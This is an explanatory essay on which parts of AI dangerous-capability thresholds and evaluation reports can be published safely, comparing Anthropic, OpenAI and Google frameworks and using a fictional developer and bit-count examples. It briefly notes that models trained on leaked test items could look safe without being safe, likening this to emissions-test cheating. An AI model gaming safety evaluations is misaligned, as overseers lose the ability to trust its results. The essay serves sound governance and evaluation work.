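# Which Parts of a Dangerous-Capability Threshold Can Be Published Safely

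## What a capability threshold contains and what publishing it could give away

A capability threshold is a stated level of AI capability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards or a halt. Developers set thresholds for abilities that could contribute to very large harms, most often helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks and automating AI research. They test new models against these thresholds. If a model reaches or comes close to one, they have to secure its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft, restrict who may use it, delay its release or stop training it.

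METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of frontier AI safety policies in 2023, and a company piloted one that September. By December 2025 twelve companies had published a policy, and METR found capability thresholds in nine of them (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). A California law, SB 53, now requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds.

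The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the industry's own safety body, compares capability thresholds with the main alternatives. A compute threshold is based on the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, since a small model can be harmful and a large one harmless. A risk threshold caps the probability and size of the harm itself, as aviation regulators do, but nobody can yet estimate those figures reliably for AI. Capability thresholds became the usual compromise. However, a capability threshold has to describe something dangerous in enough detail for someone to test for it, which could help an attacker in a way that a compute figure could not.

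The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the field, describes these policies as built on if-then commitments: if a model can meaningfully help novices create and deploy weapons of mass destruction, the developer adds security, access controls and monitoring. Whether a model meets the condition can have large consequences for the developer's work. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the company's highest threshold for cyber capability. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and restricted the model's access to networks and tools. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company reported that it had paused part of its training for two weeks and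 that its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. It attributed the slowdown to both Astra and a separate security incident. Its new monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covered. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI concluded that the model did meet the threshold.

Crossing a threshold is expensive, and the company that pays is often the one that wrote the threshold, ran the test and interpreted the result. Outsiders therefore have good reason to ask for the details of each step, but some of those details might also interest an attacker.

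### The six elements

Larkfield, a fictional AI developer, adopts a rule that only vetted users may access any model that would let a handful of science graduates make and use a biological weapon able to kill a thousand people. The rule and the work behind it have six elements that Larkfield could choose to publish.

| Element | Larkfield's version | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Risk domain | Biological weapons | Fixes what Larkfield tests for and which safeguards are relevant |
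| Actor class | Up to five science graduates with a modest budget and no state backing | Sets whose abilities the model would have to raise |
| Severity level | At least 1,000 deaths | Separates the outcomes that trigger the rule from lesser ones |
| Rationale | Such groups fail at a few steps that call for practical experience; a model that coached them past those steps would remove the main obstacle | Connects a test result to a real danger and explains why the line sits where it does |
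| Evaluation design | 200 volunteers attempt a set of harmless tasks, half with web search, half with web search and the model; the model crosses the threshold if its group succeeds at least twice as often | Turns the rule into a measurement |
| Task specifics | The tasks themselves, with materials, steps, correct answers and marking notes | Lets someone else rerun the test or check the marking |

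The harmless tasks in Larkfield's trial are proxy tasks, which testers choose because they need skills similar to those of a dangerous one.

Each element can be published in more or less detail. Larkfield could publish its rationale as it stands in the table, or it could also name the steps at which amateurs get stuck. Both versions count as rationale, but an attacker could learn much more from the second. A rule such as "always publish the rationale" is therefore of little use unless it specifies the level of detail.

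### Uplift and disclosure uplift

Uplift is how much better someone does a task with a given aid than with what they already had. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) expresses it as the performance of people who have the model divided by the performance of people who have only ordinary tools. Suppose that 12 of Larkfield's 100 volunteers with only web search complete the tasks, and 30 of the 100 who also have the model do. The uplift is 30 ÷ 12 = 2.5, and the model has crossed the threshold. This measurement depends on a fair comparison group. If Larkfield had denied the first group web search, fewer of them would have succeeded and the model would have looked more dangerous than it is.

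The ratio doesn't reflect how many successes are added. A rise from 1 success in 100 to 3 gives an uplift of 3, while a rise from 40 to 80 gives only 2, though it adds twenty times as many successes. If nobody succeeds unaided, the ratio is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues say that result calls for the closest scrutiny. Organisations also define "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), researchers at RAND count any gain in human performance from access to AI, the UK's AI Safety Institute ties the term to harmful tasks by bad actors, and OpenAI, on the rare occasions it used the word, meant the improvement of one model over another.

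Disclosure uplift is the uplift an attacker gets from reading a published threshold document, rather than from using the AI model. The baseline includes everything else the attacker could get, including textbooks, other companies' reports and the models themselves. If 12 in 100 attackers would succeed with or without Larkfield's document, the document provides no uplift, however alarming it is to read. Nobody can run that trial on real attackers, so the judgement has to rest on reasoning about what attackers lack.

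Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, worked out much of that reasoning for AI research in general. On the attacker's side, they ask whether the attacker would have discovered the knowledge or got it from others anyway, and whether the attacker can absorb and apply it. Publication most helps people in their "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to find it themselves. A state weapons programme may be above this zone and a complete beginner below it. The zone also depends on what is published. Ready-made code extends it to less skilled people, while a deep scientific insight can help even people near the front of the field.

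Shevlane and Dafoe weigh this against what defenders gain. A software company can often patch a flaw within weeks and send the patch to every user automatically, so publishing software flaws tends to favour defence, at least once the company has had time to prepare. By contrast, when a researcher showed in 2003 how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, the only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively argue that publishing AI research favours defence less than publishing software flaws does, because AI misuse often exploits social habits that nobody can patch, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone.

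A threshold document has some defensive value. If a health ministry learns which kinds of attack a developer thinks small groups may soon be able to carry out, it can start to prepare. For that it needs the risk domain, actor class and severity level far more than the test questions. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately left non-security benefits out of their calculation, though they noted that openness helps outsiders hold laboratories to account. That accountability is the main reason to publish thresholds, so their framework can only partly determine what to publish.

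### Questions to ask of an element

A threshold can state an end, such as "kill a thousand people", or the means to it, such as steps, materials and techniques. Publishing the end tells nothing new to someone who already wants to do it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda by AI scientists from several countries, makes a similar distinction. It says that a company or country may have a self-interest in warning others that a new system poses a global risk of criminal misuse, but that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share. Elicitation is the prompting, tools and further training that testers use to bring out the most a model can do.

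*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), an early statement of the hazards of reporting evaluations, warned that a bad actor could take an elicitation technique that brings out a dangerous ability in one model and use it on similar models. It urged most caution where finding the technique had taken creativity, expert knowledge or long experiment. It also advised caution with models that researchers had deliberately trained to be dangerous, and with test datasets, because someone could train another model on the datasets and so teach it the ability the test was meant to detect.

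*Is it already public?* If attackers can easily find a fact elsewhere, repeating it adds little. However, Shevlane and Dafoe reject the excuse that another group will soon publish the same thing; they want researchers to ask which decision they would like the whole field to make. A public fact can also become more useful to attackers when a credible source repeats it. If twenty papers each explain differently why amateurs fail, a developer with specialists on staff that endorses one explanation tells readers which to believe.

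*Does it point to a usable model?* Larkfield's rule doesn't name a model, but a test result does. An attacker who reads that a particular model crossed the threshold learns which one to seek out. This matters most when anyone can download that model or when its safeguards are weak. *Position: Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026), a paper on AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, raises the problem with model cards, the fact sheets that developers publish about their models. A card that describes a model's safeguards helps honest users choose a well-protected model, but it also helps offenders find an unprotected one.

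The two remaining questions are whether the element narrows an attacker's search and whether it becomes dangerous when combined with other published pieces. Both are easier to understand with numbers.

### How much a disclosure narrows the search

Suppose that an invented process has 40 steps, and that Larkfield's specialists know which three are the bottlenecks, the ones that defeat most amateurs. An attacker who knows there are three bottlenecks but has no idea which they are faces

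40 × 39 × 38 ÷ 6 = 9,880

possible combinations. (The division by 6 removes the different orders in which one could list the same three steps.) If Larkfield names the three, it picks out one combination from the 9,880. Information theorists measure this in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that cuts the possibilities in half. The base-2 logarithm of 9,880 is about 13.3, so the disclosure is worth about 13.3 bits.

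Naming the actor class discloses much less. If Larkfield recognises three classes, say the lone novice, the small trained group and the state programme, then naming one conveys log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits. That information shows whom Larkfield is worried about but reveals nothing about the means they might use.

The figure of 13.3 bits assumes that every combination seems equally likely to the attacker, which will seldom be true. An attacker with some laboratory experience might already suspect six steps, which allow only 20 combinations of three, so the same sentence from Larkfield gives that attacker about 4.3 bits. The Goldilocks zone applies here too, because a novice learns more from the sentence but may be able to do less with it.

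Reviewing documents one at a time can miss what they reveal together. Suppose Larkfield mentions in passing that all three bottlenecks are in the last ten steps, which leaves 120 possible combinations. A rival company describes the skills it tests, and a careful reader can infer that the bottlenecks are among twelve particular steps, which alone would leave 220. If only four steps are in both groups, someone who reads both documents can narrow the 9,880 original combinations to 4, although neither company has named a bottleneck. A reviewer who checks Larkfield's draft only against Larkfield's other documents would miss this.

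Bits measure how much a disclosure narrows the possibilities, but not how much harm could follow. A random ten-digit catalogue number carries about 33 bits and may be useless to everyone. Yet a single bit can be valuable. Shevlane and colleagues cite the remark that the most valuable secret about the nuclear bomb in the 1940s was that it was possible. Counting bits is useful for comparing two versions of the same passage, or for noticing that a vague sentence is more specific than it looked. Someone who knows the field still has to judge what an attacker could do with the information.

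### Three reasons for withholding

Developers keep parts of their threshold work back for at least three reasons, which are easy to run together under a word like "sensitive".

Besides the risk of misuse, publishing a test could make its results unreliable. AI developers train models on text from the internet, and if that text includes the test questions and answers, a model can do well on them without having the ability, or learn to look safe on them without being safe. Shevlane and colleagues describe how this could happen accidentally, when a dataset posted online ends up in the training data, or deliberately, which they compare to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. They suggest keeping some tests private. This concern applies even to tests with harmless questions, such as arithmetic.

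The remaining reason to withhold details is commercial secrecy. Test results reveal how good an unreleased product is, and elicitation methods can be valuable know-how. Shevlane and colleagues add a safety argument, which is that a rival that learns it is falling behind may cut corners to catch up. They suggest that developers could tell one another only that a model has passed some high threshold, and withhold the details until deployment. But a company can also invoke secrecy to protect itself from criticism. The Russian-language article *Контроль публикаций отчетов о рисках ИИ OpenAI и Anthropic* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI and Anthropic wanted control over what outside evaluators publish, for fear of exposing trade secrets. According to the same report, researchers worried that what the companies call a trade secret is often also information about risk.

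The three reasons should be considered separately because they justify different degrees of secrecy. Larkfield's proxy tasks are harmless to read, but a leak would ruin the trial, so it can show them to any reviewer who will keep them offline and publish them once it has retired the test. Its elicitation methods might help an attacker for years. Commercial secrecy is a reason to withhold results from competitors, but a weak reason to withhold them from a regulator bound to confidentiality. None of the three reasons gives much ground for hiding the number of volunteers or the pass mark. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI tests, has separate entries for legal or strategic limits on publication and tests that went unreported; for techniques that keep a test valid or support transparency when its makers cannot release it in full; and for how evaluators weighed openness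 against misuse. For details too hazardous to print, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, recommends attestation, in which an independent party publicly states that it has seen the withheld material and what it concluded.

### The five accountability checks

Researchers who want safety standards for AI are increasingly unwilling to take developers at their word. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that such standards cannot be developed by relying on opaque judgement, and that the science is not ready for "auditing", since companies do not yet make structured claims that an auditor could verify or refute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found few outside assessments of whether developers follow their own policies, partly because public information is scarce and standardised external audits do not exist.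 To hold a developer or regulator to account, outsiders need to be able to do five things.

- *Tell whether a model crossed the threshold.* Anyone who knows that Larkfield's pass mark is a doubling, and that 30 volunteers succeeded with the model against 12 without, can see that it did.
- *Notice whether someone moved the threshold.* Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has separate sections on its updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, so a reader knows which earlier wording to look up.
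- *Judge whether the tests measure the capability.* If Larkfield had given its volunteers only a written quiz, a biologist could object that the threshold concerns practical work.
- *Contest the level.* *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives OpenAI partial credit for defining severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but objects that the company never explicitly ties its capability thresholds to that definition.
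- *Compare developers.* Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, point out that one and the same model could reach OpenAI's High level for cyber capability without triggering Google DeepMind's threshold, because OpenAI looks at what a model can do and Google DeepMind at the additional harm to expect.

Regulators can fail these checks as completely as companies can. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes a secret framework that the US government uses to evaluate which frontier models developers may release. The advocacy group Protect Democracy filed a records request and a lawsuit to learn what the policy was, and the government handed over 132 pages, which by Marcus's account revealed it only "very partly". A developer whose model was blocked under the framework might learn something about where the threshold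 was, but the public could not tell whether a model had crossed it or whether officials had since changed it.

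## How companies word their thresholds: risk domain, actor and severity

Unlike the US government, the leading companies publish the wording of their thresholds. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, reached version 3.1 in April. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is older, but OpenAI still used it to classify Astra in September 2026. Two weeks earlier, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) had reported that the company was rewriting the framework.

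The table splits the three companies' chemical and biological thresholds into risk domain, actor class and severity level, and adds the baseline each company uses to measure uplift. The last two rows give a cyber threshold and an AI-research threshold for contrast.

| Threshold | Risk domain | Actor class | Severity level | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | Chemical and biological weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" | Not stated |
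| Anthropic, novel weapons | New chemical and biological weapons | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes | Comparable to or worse than COVID-19 | The best AI models of 2023 |
| OpenAI, High | Known biological and chemical threats | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage (the framework's general definition of severe harm) | Tools available in 2021 |
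| OpenAI, Critical | New biological threats, or fully automated production of new or regulated ones | An expert, or no human at all | Could kill millions | Not stated |
| Google, tracked level | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Low to medium resourced actors | "Significant but not severe" | No generative AI |
| Google, critical level | The same | The same | "Severe" | No generative AI |
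| OpenAI, Critical (cyber) | Cyberattacks on many well-protected systems | No human, or someone who supplies only a goal | Possible catastrophe | Not stated |
| Anthropic, automated research | AI research and development | None; the yardstick is Anthropic's own research staff | Replacement of the whole staff, or a doubled pace of AI progress | Progress without much help from AI |

A full list of risk domains lets readers see what a company has left out. Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) called this exclusion odd, though he understood the argument that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough on their own. OpenAI has no threshold for nuclear and radiological weapons, which it lists as a topic for research. It publishes five criteria for giving a domain a threshold, based partly on a Meta framework. The route to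 harm must be plausible, the capability must be measurable, and the harm must be severe, newly possible since 2021, and either immediate or beyond remedy. Critics can use these criteria to argue that OpenAI has overlooked a domain.

The actor classes are harder to compare because Anthropic and OpenAI describe their less capable attackers by education, while Google describes them by resources. All three descriptions fit a chemistry graduate with no money reasonably well, but none clearly covers a millionaire with no scientific training.

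The companies also use different baselines, which can change whether a model crosses a threshold. Suppose 10% of teams would succeed at a task with the tools of 2021, 15% with the best AI models of 2023, and 30% with a new model. The new model's uplift is threefold over the first baseline and twofold over the second. If both companies set their threshold at 2.5 times the baseline, the model would cross only the threshold of the company that uses the 2021 baseline.

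The companies' wording is vaguest on severity. OpenAI gives figures. Anthropic names a pandemic for its novel-weapons threshold, but for its other weapons threshold it relies on the word "catastrophic", using the ordinary meaning rather than a legal definition. Google does not define "significant" or "severe", so readers cannot tell where its tracked level ends and its critical level begins.

The cyber threshold barely specifies an actor class, because the attacker's skill no longer matters if the model can do everything itself. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objects to similar language in the lower cyber threshold, High, which requires a model to automate attacks or the discovery of flaws. It points out that AI could make human hackers far more effective before it automates their work.

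Anthropic's AI-research threshold contains nothing of use to an attacker, but outsiders would struggle to check whether it has been crossed because much of the evidence is inside the company. The threshold is crossed if models replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, probably because of automation. Anthropic explains that if computing power and efficiency together normally improve ninefold in a year, a doubled pace means two years' progress in one, or 9 × 9 = 81-fold.

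Even so, publishing the wording improved it. In February 2026 the threshold was the point at which a model could compress two years of AI progress into one. According to Anthropic's log of policy updates (2026), readers noted that the language could be clearer, and the company acknowledged that the phrase might mean either twice the progress or twice the productivity of each researcher. In April it specified that it meant twice the progress. In July it added that a model has not crossed the threshold if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down, so that overall progress stays constant.

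### How Anthropic reworded its novel-weapons threshold

Anthropic's weapons thresholds have changed several times. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on the October 2024 policy, quotes a single threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The threshold concerned people with basic scientific backgrounds, and Anthropic assumed they had funding and up to a year, but no specialist expertise. In March 2025 the company added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes.

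Version 3.0, which Anthropic adopted on 24 February 2026, had two thresholds limited to chemical and biological weapons. The threshold for non-novel weapons covered people with basic technical backgrounds, and its wording has not changed since. The threshold for novel weapons covered teams backed by experts and harm far beyond that of COVID-19. Anthropic rewrote this second threshold in version 3.3, on 26 May, and version 3.4 keeps the new text.

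| Part of the threshold | Version 3.0 (February 2026) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Actor class | Threat actors, "for example, moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | A well-resourced team, with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes |
| Severity level | Damage far beyond past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19 |
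| What the model must do | "Significantly help" the actors to make or obtain weapons and deploy them | Stand in for one of a small number of world-leading specialists, perhaps hundreds, so that the team can complete the whole project |
| Baseline | Not stated | The best AI models of 2023 |

The current threshold is wider than the February one in that it sets a lower severity level. It is also narrower, because significant help no longer counts unless it replaces scarce expertise. A hypothetical model that lets a team without a leading specialist cause about as much harm as COVID-19 did would cross the current threshold but not the February one, which required far greater harm. Another model might be unable to replace a specialist but make a team that already has one much more likely to build something far worse than COVID-19. That model would cross only the February threshold.

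In the policy's changelog, Anthropic wrote that version 3.3 "revises" the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". But two days later, in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, a report on that model's abilities and risks, it called the change a clarification of what it had always meant. ConductAtlas, a service that monitors companies' terms, reproduces the system card passage in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. In that passage, Anthropic adds that its earlier arguments for why a model had not crossed the old threshold would also work for the new one.

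Whether that claim holds depends on Anthropic's earlier arguments. If Anthropic had argued that a model gave expert teams no significant help of any kind, the argument still applies. If it had argued only that the model could not contribute to harm far beyond COVID-19, the argument does not rule out a contribution to harm on the scale of COVID-19, which is now enough to meet the threshold. ConductAtlas also points out that Anthropic alone decided that the change was a clarification, and that regulators or outside reviewers might disagree.

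Mowshowitz objects that the new wording covers only models that substitute for scarce expertise. He thinks this is a reasonable main scenario but worries about watching nothing else. He also expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, its developer will modify the threshold or find another way to ignore the result. He accepts that companies sometimes have good reasons to relax a rule, but thinks they should need much better reasons than they do now, especially when a decision is pending.

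The new text does narrow the threshold, because it leaves out cases like the second invented model. "Clarification" is therefore too mild a word, whatever Anthropic originally intended. However, the lower severity level counts against the suspicion that the company simply made its threshold easier to stay under. The timing also does not show that it changed the rule for the sake of Opus 4.8.

Outsiders could have this argument only because Anthropic publishes the full text of each version, with marked-up comparisons for most. The changelog's single sentence mentions neither the new severity level nor the new test. A reader with only that sentence would have known that something had changed, but not that one part had become stricter and another looser.

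Google's update of April 2026 is a similar case. Google DeepMind added a short note about the new tracked levels to its post on the previous version, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, observed that this was the company's first version without a press release. The analysis still identified the new levels, the merging of two risk domains and the stronger security standard, and criticised the framework for relying on internal judgement with little external accountability.

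Publishing a threshold's wording also lets readers notice small shifts in how a company applies it. To meet the threshold in OpenAI's framework, a model must be able to find and exploit flaws "without human intervention". When OpenAI announced that Astra met the threshold, it wrote that the model could do this "without a person guiding each step", which could allow for occasional human help. OpenAI may only have been putting the rule into plainer language, but readers who have both texts can ask whether the meaning changed.

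A threshold's wording cannot show whether a company applied it correctly. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, by a group of outside reviewers, compared Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold with the public evidence on a later model, Mythos 5.1. The reviewers agreed that the model probably did not cross the threshold. But they could not tell whether one automated test had given it enough computing resources to show its full ability, and they wanted an independent party to examine the unpublished evidence.

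### What the wording tells an attacker

The risk domain and the severity level state an end rather than the means to it, so they give an attacker almost nothing.

It is harder to judge whether precise descriptions of the actor are safe to publish. Anthropic has published that it has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs, and it might be showing would-be attackers what defenders believe a serious attempt requires. A group with less money could keep raising funds, and a group that already has enough could be encouraged.

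The figures are too coarse to help an attacker much. Suppose an attacker thinks an attack could cost anywhere from $10,000 to $1 billion. That range contains five tenfold steps, and "millions" narrows it to one of them, which conveys log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. Naming the three bottlenecks in Larkfield's invented process conveyed 13.3 bits. Anthropic explains that it chose the sort of team that would be realistic for a threat actor, so the figures describe who might attempt an attack rather than what it would cost.

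A test result can change that, because if a company announces that a model has crossed this threshold, the description of the team becomes a public judgement that such a team could succeed with that model. Developers should therefore choose figures they would still be willing to leave in print after a positive result. Removing them at that point would draw attention to them and look like moving the threshold. "Millions of dollars" is a reasonable level of detail. An itemised budget would give an attacker more information and would hardly help anyone hold the company to account.

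The most revealing phrase in Anthropic's threshold is that scarce human expertise is "currently the primary barrier" to developing new weapons of this kind. This is part of the rationale, which Anthropic has placed inside the threshold itself. An attacker who had thought money, materials, equipment, expertise and secrecy equally likely to be the main obstacle would again learn about 2.3 bits from the phrase, and would have more reason to believe it because it comes from a company that employs specialists.

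Still, OpenAI also lists expert knowledge among the things a model could make more accessible, and neither company's threshold specifies the discipline in which experts are scarce. Anthropic's wording allowed Mowshowitz to object that the company was watching only one route. The wording clearly helps critics and is of little use to attackers, but the balance would be different if Anthropic had also named the missing skill.

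Companies could safely publish some of the figures they leave out. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the High threshold for biological and chemical weapons for not specifying whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. Among 100,000 people with the right background, that could mean 10 people or all 100,000. If OpenAI specified one in a hundred, attackers would not learn how to succeed or whether they would be among those who did. Google could also safely define "severe" by a number of deaths. Leaving these figures out protects only the company, by giving it more freedom to interpret its own rule.

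### Withheld or undecided

When a framework omits a detail, the company may be withholding it or may not have decided on it yet. Readers can't tell which from the text, but the two cases call for different remedies.

Google's framework omits the values of its alert thresholds, which are set slightly below each critical level to catch a model that might reach that level before the next full assessment. Google says that it defines these thresholds and that they may draw on test results and expert judgement. It also measures uplift in "reference scenarios" that the framework does not describe. Google has a good reason to withhold these scenarios, since they might well help an attacker, but an independent reviewer could read them and attest that they are sensible.

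The alert thresholds are more troubling because Google allows itself to move them. If a model reaches one but Google judges that the risk is acceptable and the critical level is still distant, it may update the alert threshold as part of its response. This can be legitimate, since an alert that triggers too early needs adjusting. But nobody outside Google can see how far or how often an alert threshold has moved, whereas Anthropic's critics could compare two public texts. Google could publish the date and direction of each change without revealing the thresholds themselves.

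Anthropic has no finished document setting out its evaluation criteria that a reviewer could read, even under a confidentiality agreement. Version 3.0 of its policy says that the company "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, and version 3.4 repeats the sentence.

Anthropic adopted this flexibility in October 2024, when it stopped relying on tests specified in advance and began to require an argument that a model was far enough from each threshold. According to the policy's changelog, fixed tests can miss new risks or signal danger too soon, and the most accurate tests change too often for the board to approve them beforehand.

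The reasons for the change are sound, but looser commitments make violations harder to identify. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the earlier, stricter policy, it reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, that some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, and that tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the safety margin the policy mentioned. By the company's account, none of these lapses was serious. It could identify the late tests and the missing margin as lapses because the policy had contained a number.

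A company that has not decided something can still commit to what it will do in the meantime. In 2025 OpenAI had not worked out what safeguards a model at its Critical level would need, so it committed in its framework to halt further development until it had specified them. Once the company had classified Astra as Critical, outsiders could ask whether it had specified those safeguards or halted development. For evaluations, Anthropic could promise to publish the type of test and the pass mark before it tests each model. It could then still improve its methods between models, but could not choose a pass mark after seeing the score.

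Frameworks would be easier to judge if they labelled each gap as withheld or undecided. These labels reveal no operational details, and they discourage companies from implying they have a secret method when they have not yet designed one.

### Intermediate warning levels

The highest thresholds describe complete projects, such as designing and deploying a new weapon. Nobody can ethically test whether a model enables an entire project, so developers test parts and infer the rest. This favours the conclusion that a model has not crossed the threshold, because testers need evidence about every part to show that it has, and a single missing or doubtful part is enough to rule that out.

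Suppose Larkfield's threshold requires five skills, and its testers are 80% confident that a model has each one. If these judgements are independent, the probability that the model has all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Larkfield can truthfully report that the model probably has not crossed the threshold, even though the model probably has any given skill. If Larkfield also had a warning level that required any three of the five skills, the probability that the model had reached it would be about 94%.

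Companies already act between thresholds without defined intermediate levels. Anthropic treats several Claude models as having crossed the non-novel threshold but not the novel one. According to Mowshowitz, the report on one of them, Claude Mythos 5, contained evidence of considerable uplift, and Anthropic played some of it down but still imposed very strict filters on anything biological. The filters may have been a good decision, but a company that adds safeguards at its own discretion can also remove them. An intermediate level would turn the decision into a commitment that outsiders could check. Anthropic suggests that earlier or more easily measured levels with lighter safeguards may be sensible for its AI-research threshold.

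Google's tracked levels put part of this idea into practice. A model that reaches one receives safeguards and a risk assessment in proportion to the danger. Only a model at a critical level also needs a safety case, a structured argument that the company has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* presents the tracked levels as an improvement. However, Google's lower weapons level differs from its critical one in the severity of the harm, so it does not help with a model that has most but not all of the abilities needed for a severe attack.

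Extra levels have drawbacks. They require more testing and give a company more thresholds it could move. They also mean more announcements about how far each model has progressed, which could direct attackers to the most useful model.

The largest danger is in how a company defines the levels. The obvious method is to assign one level to each bottleneck, because a model's help matters most at those steps. If Larkfield published three such levels, it would reveal which three of its 40 steps are the bottlenecks. If it also arranged them from easiest to hardest, it would identify one of 40 × 39 × 38 = 59,280 possible ordered lists, which is about 15.9 bits of information. That is more than any disclosure considered so far would reveal, and it would be in the part of the document that companies publish most readily.

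Larkfield can avoid this by defining its levels through results. It could announce a first level when volunteers with the model succeed 1.25 times as often as those without it, a second at 1.5 times, and the full threshold at 2 times. It could also measure the time volunteers take or the number of expert corrections they need, or require any three of five skills without naming them. Outsiders could then see how close a model had come to the threshold and which safeguards were due. Reviewers bound to confidentiality could check that the underlying tasks covered the real bottlenecks.

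## Two standards for reporting evaluations: the Frontier Model Forum tiers and STREAM

When a company defines its thresholds through test results, outsiders can check whether a model crossed them only if the company reports the tests properly. Companies put most of these results in model reports, also called system cards or model cards, usually published with a new model. Two documents from 2025 give guidance on what to report about biology tests. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, published in March, sorts information by how widely a developer can safely share it. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, which followed in August and also covers chemistry, lists what readers need to judge a test for themselves.

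The Forum based its tiers on discussions among its member companies and experts in the field. STREAM comes mostly from people at research organisations, including METR, and draws on consultations with 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies. In effect, the Forum's tiers limit how much to publish, while STREAM sets a minimum. The two are compatible for most kinds of information, but in a few places that minimum exceeds the Forum's limit.

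### The three tiers

The Frontier Model Forum is concerned that publication could do harm in two ways. An information hazard is true information whose spread could enable harm. An attention hazard arises when publicity gives someone the idea of misusing AI, even if the text contains nothing they could use. As a precaution, the Forum says developers should share something more widely only if they are highly confident it will create neither hazard.

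The public tier covers what a research paper would normally include, such as the question the test addresses, the type of test, the main findings and the study's limitations. The next tier is for trusted networks, which can include government agencies, selected researchers, other developers and important vendors. The private tier holds information that even these networks should not generally see, mainly specific weaknesses in a model, training data and private question sets. A developer would share this information only with those responsible for protecting against the model's risks and, where appropriate, government agencies.

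The Forum sorts 18 items in all. They fit the six elements of a threshold roughly as follows. (A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that a model answers for a score.)

| Element | Where the Forum places it |
|---|---|
| Risk domain | Public, though a developer may keep the subfield private if the results make it sensitive |
| Actor class | Not listed separately. The expertise of human participants is public; a full description of the attacker would be part of the threat model |
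| Severity level | Not listed. General risk levels, such as "high" or "critical", are public |
| Rationale | The research question, main findings and limitations are public. Full threat models and detailed interpretation are for trusted networks |
| Evaluation design | The type of test, the method of analysis and the full methods for public benchmarks are public. Other in-depth methods, and techniques for enhancing a model, are for trusted networks |
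| Task specifics | One example is public, with redactions if necessary. Private question sets stay private |

Actor class and severity probably have no entries of their own because the Forum was writing about tests rather than thresholds. But a description of the participants often reveals the actor class. If Larkfield reports that its 200 volunteers were science graduates with no specialist training, readers can infer what sort of attacker it has in mind. This does little harm, since companies already publish their actor classes in their frameworks.

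How the Forum divides the rationale matters more. A threat model is an account of who might cause harm, by what route and with what help from AI. The Forum reserves "fully specified" threat models for trusted networks and would keep the most catastrophic ones mostly private, but it doesn't define "fully specified". Larkfield's statement that small groups fail at a few practical steps is a partial threat model. A list of those steps would be much fuller, and the Forum's reasoning clearly applies to it. But a company that wanted to avoid criticism could call the general statement "fully specified" too.

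### When the result changes what is safe to publish

The Frontier Model Forum marks eight of its 18 items as results-dependent, meaning the right tier may change once the developer knows the test results. These items include the names of the models tested, the example tasks, the method of analysis and the main findings.

A finding that a model has crossed a threshold can be more sensitive than the threshold itself, because it often identifies a useful model. Suppose an attacker is choosing among 20 models and doesn't know which is most useful. Naming the one that crossed the threshold conveys log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. That is far less than the 13.3 bits in Larkfield's list of bottlenecks, but the attacker can act on it immediately. Other details also become more sensitive when the model does well. A table of scores for each task then shows an attacker what to ask the model, whereas the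 table is fairly harmless if the model failed every task.

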